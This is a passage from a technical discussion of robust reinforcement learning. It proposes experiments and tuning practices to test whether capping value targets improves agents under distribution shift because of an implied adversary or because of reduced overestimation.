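Robust operators can also introduce estimation errors of their own, which Qiao and colleagues had to correct for in DROCO.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The two explanations make different predictions, which a researcher with a simulator could test.

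| Test | If the implied adversary explains the gain | If better learning explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Cap above the highest true value | No gain | Gain |
| No shift | Equal or lower return | Higher return |
| Increasingly large shifts | Best cap gets lower | Best cap stays about the same |
| Cap added to an agent that already avoids overestimation | Gain remains | Gain mostly disappears |
| Shift that affects only outcomes worth less than the cap | Little gain | Gain |

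In the first test, the researcher would start with a cap that no return can exceed, such as 100 when rewards are at most 1 and γ = 0.99, and lower it in steps. The researcher has to estimate the highest true value from measured returns, since the network's predictions may be inflated. Suppose no state yields more than 60 but the network predicts up to 80. Caps between 60 and 80 then change the targets without creating an adversary, so a gain in this range suggests better learning. This is less certain just above 60, because a better policy than the trained one might achieve slightly more.

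The fourth test needs a method that lowers overestimation but offers no lasting protection against a shift. Clipped double Q-learning is one candidate. *Regularized Q-Learning Through Robust Averaging* (Schmitt-Förster and Sutter, 2024) presents another, which lets the designer control the amount of estimation bias. The method is described as "distributionally robust", but it guards against error in the estimated maximum, not against changed dynamics. In the tabular setting it converges to the ordinary optimal policy, so with enough data the robot would take the ledge in the rain.

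A capped agent's values are supposed to be lower than its returns in the training environment, so it would be misleading to tune such a method until its predictions are as far above or below the real returns as the capped agent's are. The difference is partly deliberate pessimism and partly corrected error. Training four agents, with the cap, the other correction, both, or neither, avoids having to separate the two.

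For the last test, the researcher can alter the simulator directly. One version replaces a tenth of the next states worth more than c with falls, and another does the same to those worth less than c. The implied adversary redirects only outcomes worth more than c, so a cap that works through the adversary should help much more in the first version. The researcher can also test the cap with false sensor readings, which don't change the dynamics. If the cap helps just as much there, the benefit probably comes from something other than the adversary.

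Mandal and colleagues' experiment comes close to this standard for a chi-square target. They paired their agents, tested reversal probabilities beyond their uncertainty set, and included Double DQN, a common remedy for overestimation, in the comparison. The advantage was small at low probabilities and grew towards the edge of the set, which is hard to explain by better learning alone.

### Thresholds chosen on the test shifts

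A researcher who tries many caps in the shifted environments and reports the best will see an apparent improvement even if there is none. Suppose ten caps are equally good, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest score will then overstate that cap's true performance by 7.7 points on average. For comparison, the advantage of the robust methods in RobustRLlib was between 5.1 and 10.3 points.

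Choosing the cap in this way also gives the capped agent information about the shift that the agent it is compared with does not have. The same problem affects many other robust methods, whose published settings vary from task to task. In RobustRLlib, for example, the adversary in the offline method RAMBO has a weight of zero on Walker2d, which switches it off.

A designer could choose the cap using only the training environment, for instance by taking the lowest cap that reduces the ordinary return by no more than 5 per cent, or choose it under changes in gravity and test it under changes in friction. The ordinary agent should get the same amount of tuning, including a search over its discount factor, because a lower discount factor shortens the horizon, which is a simple form of pessimism that needs no cap.
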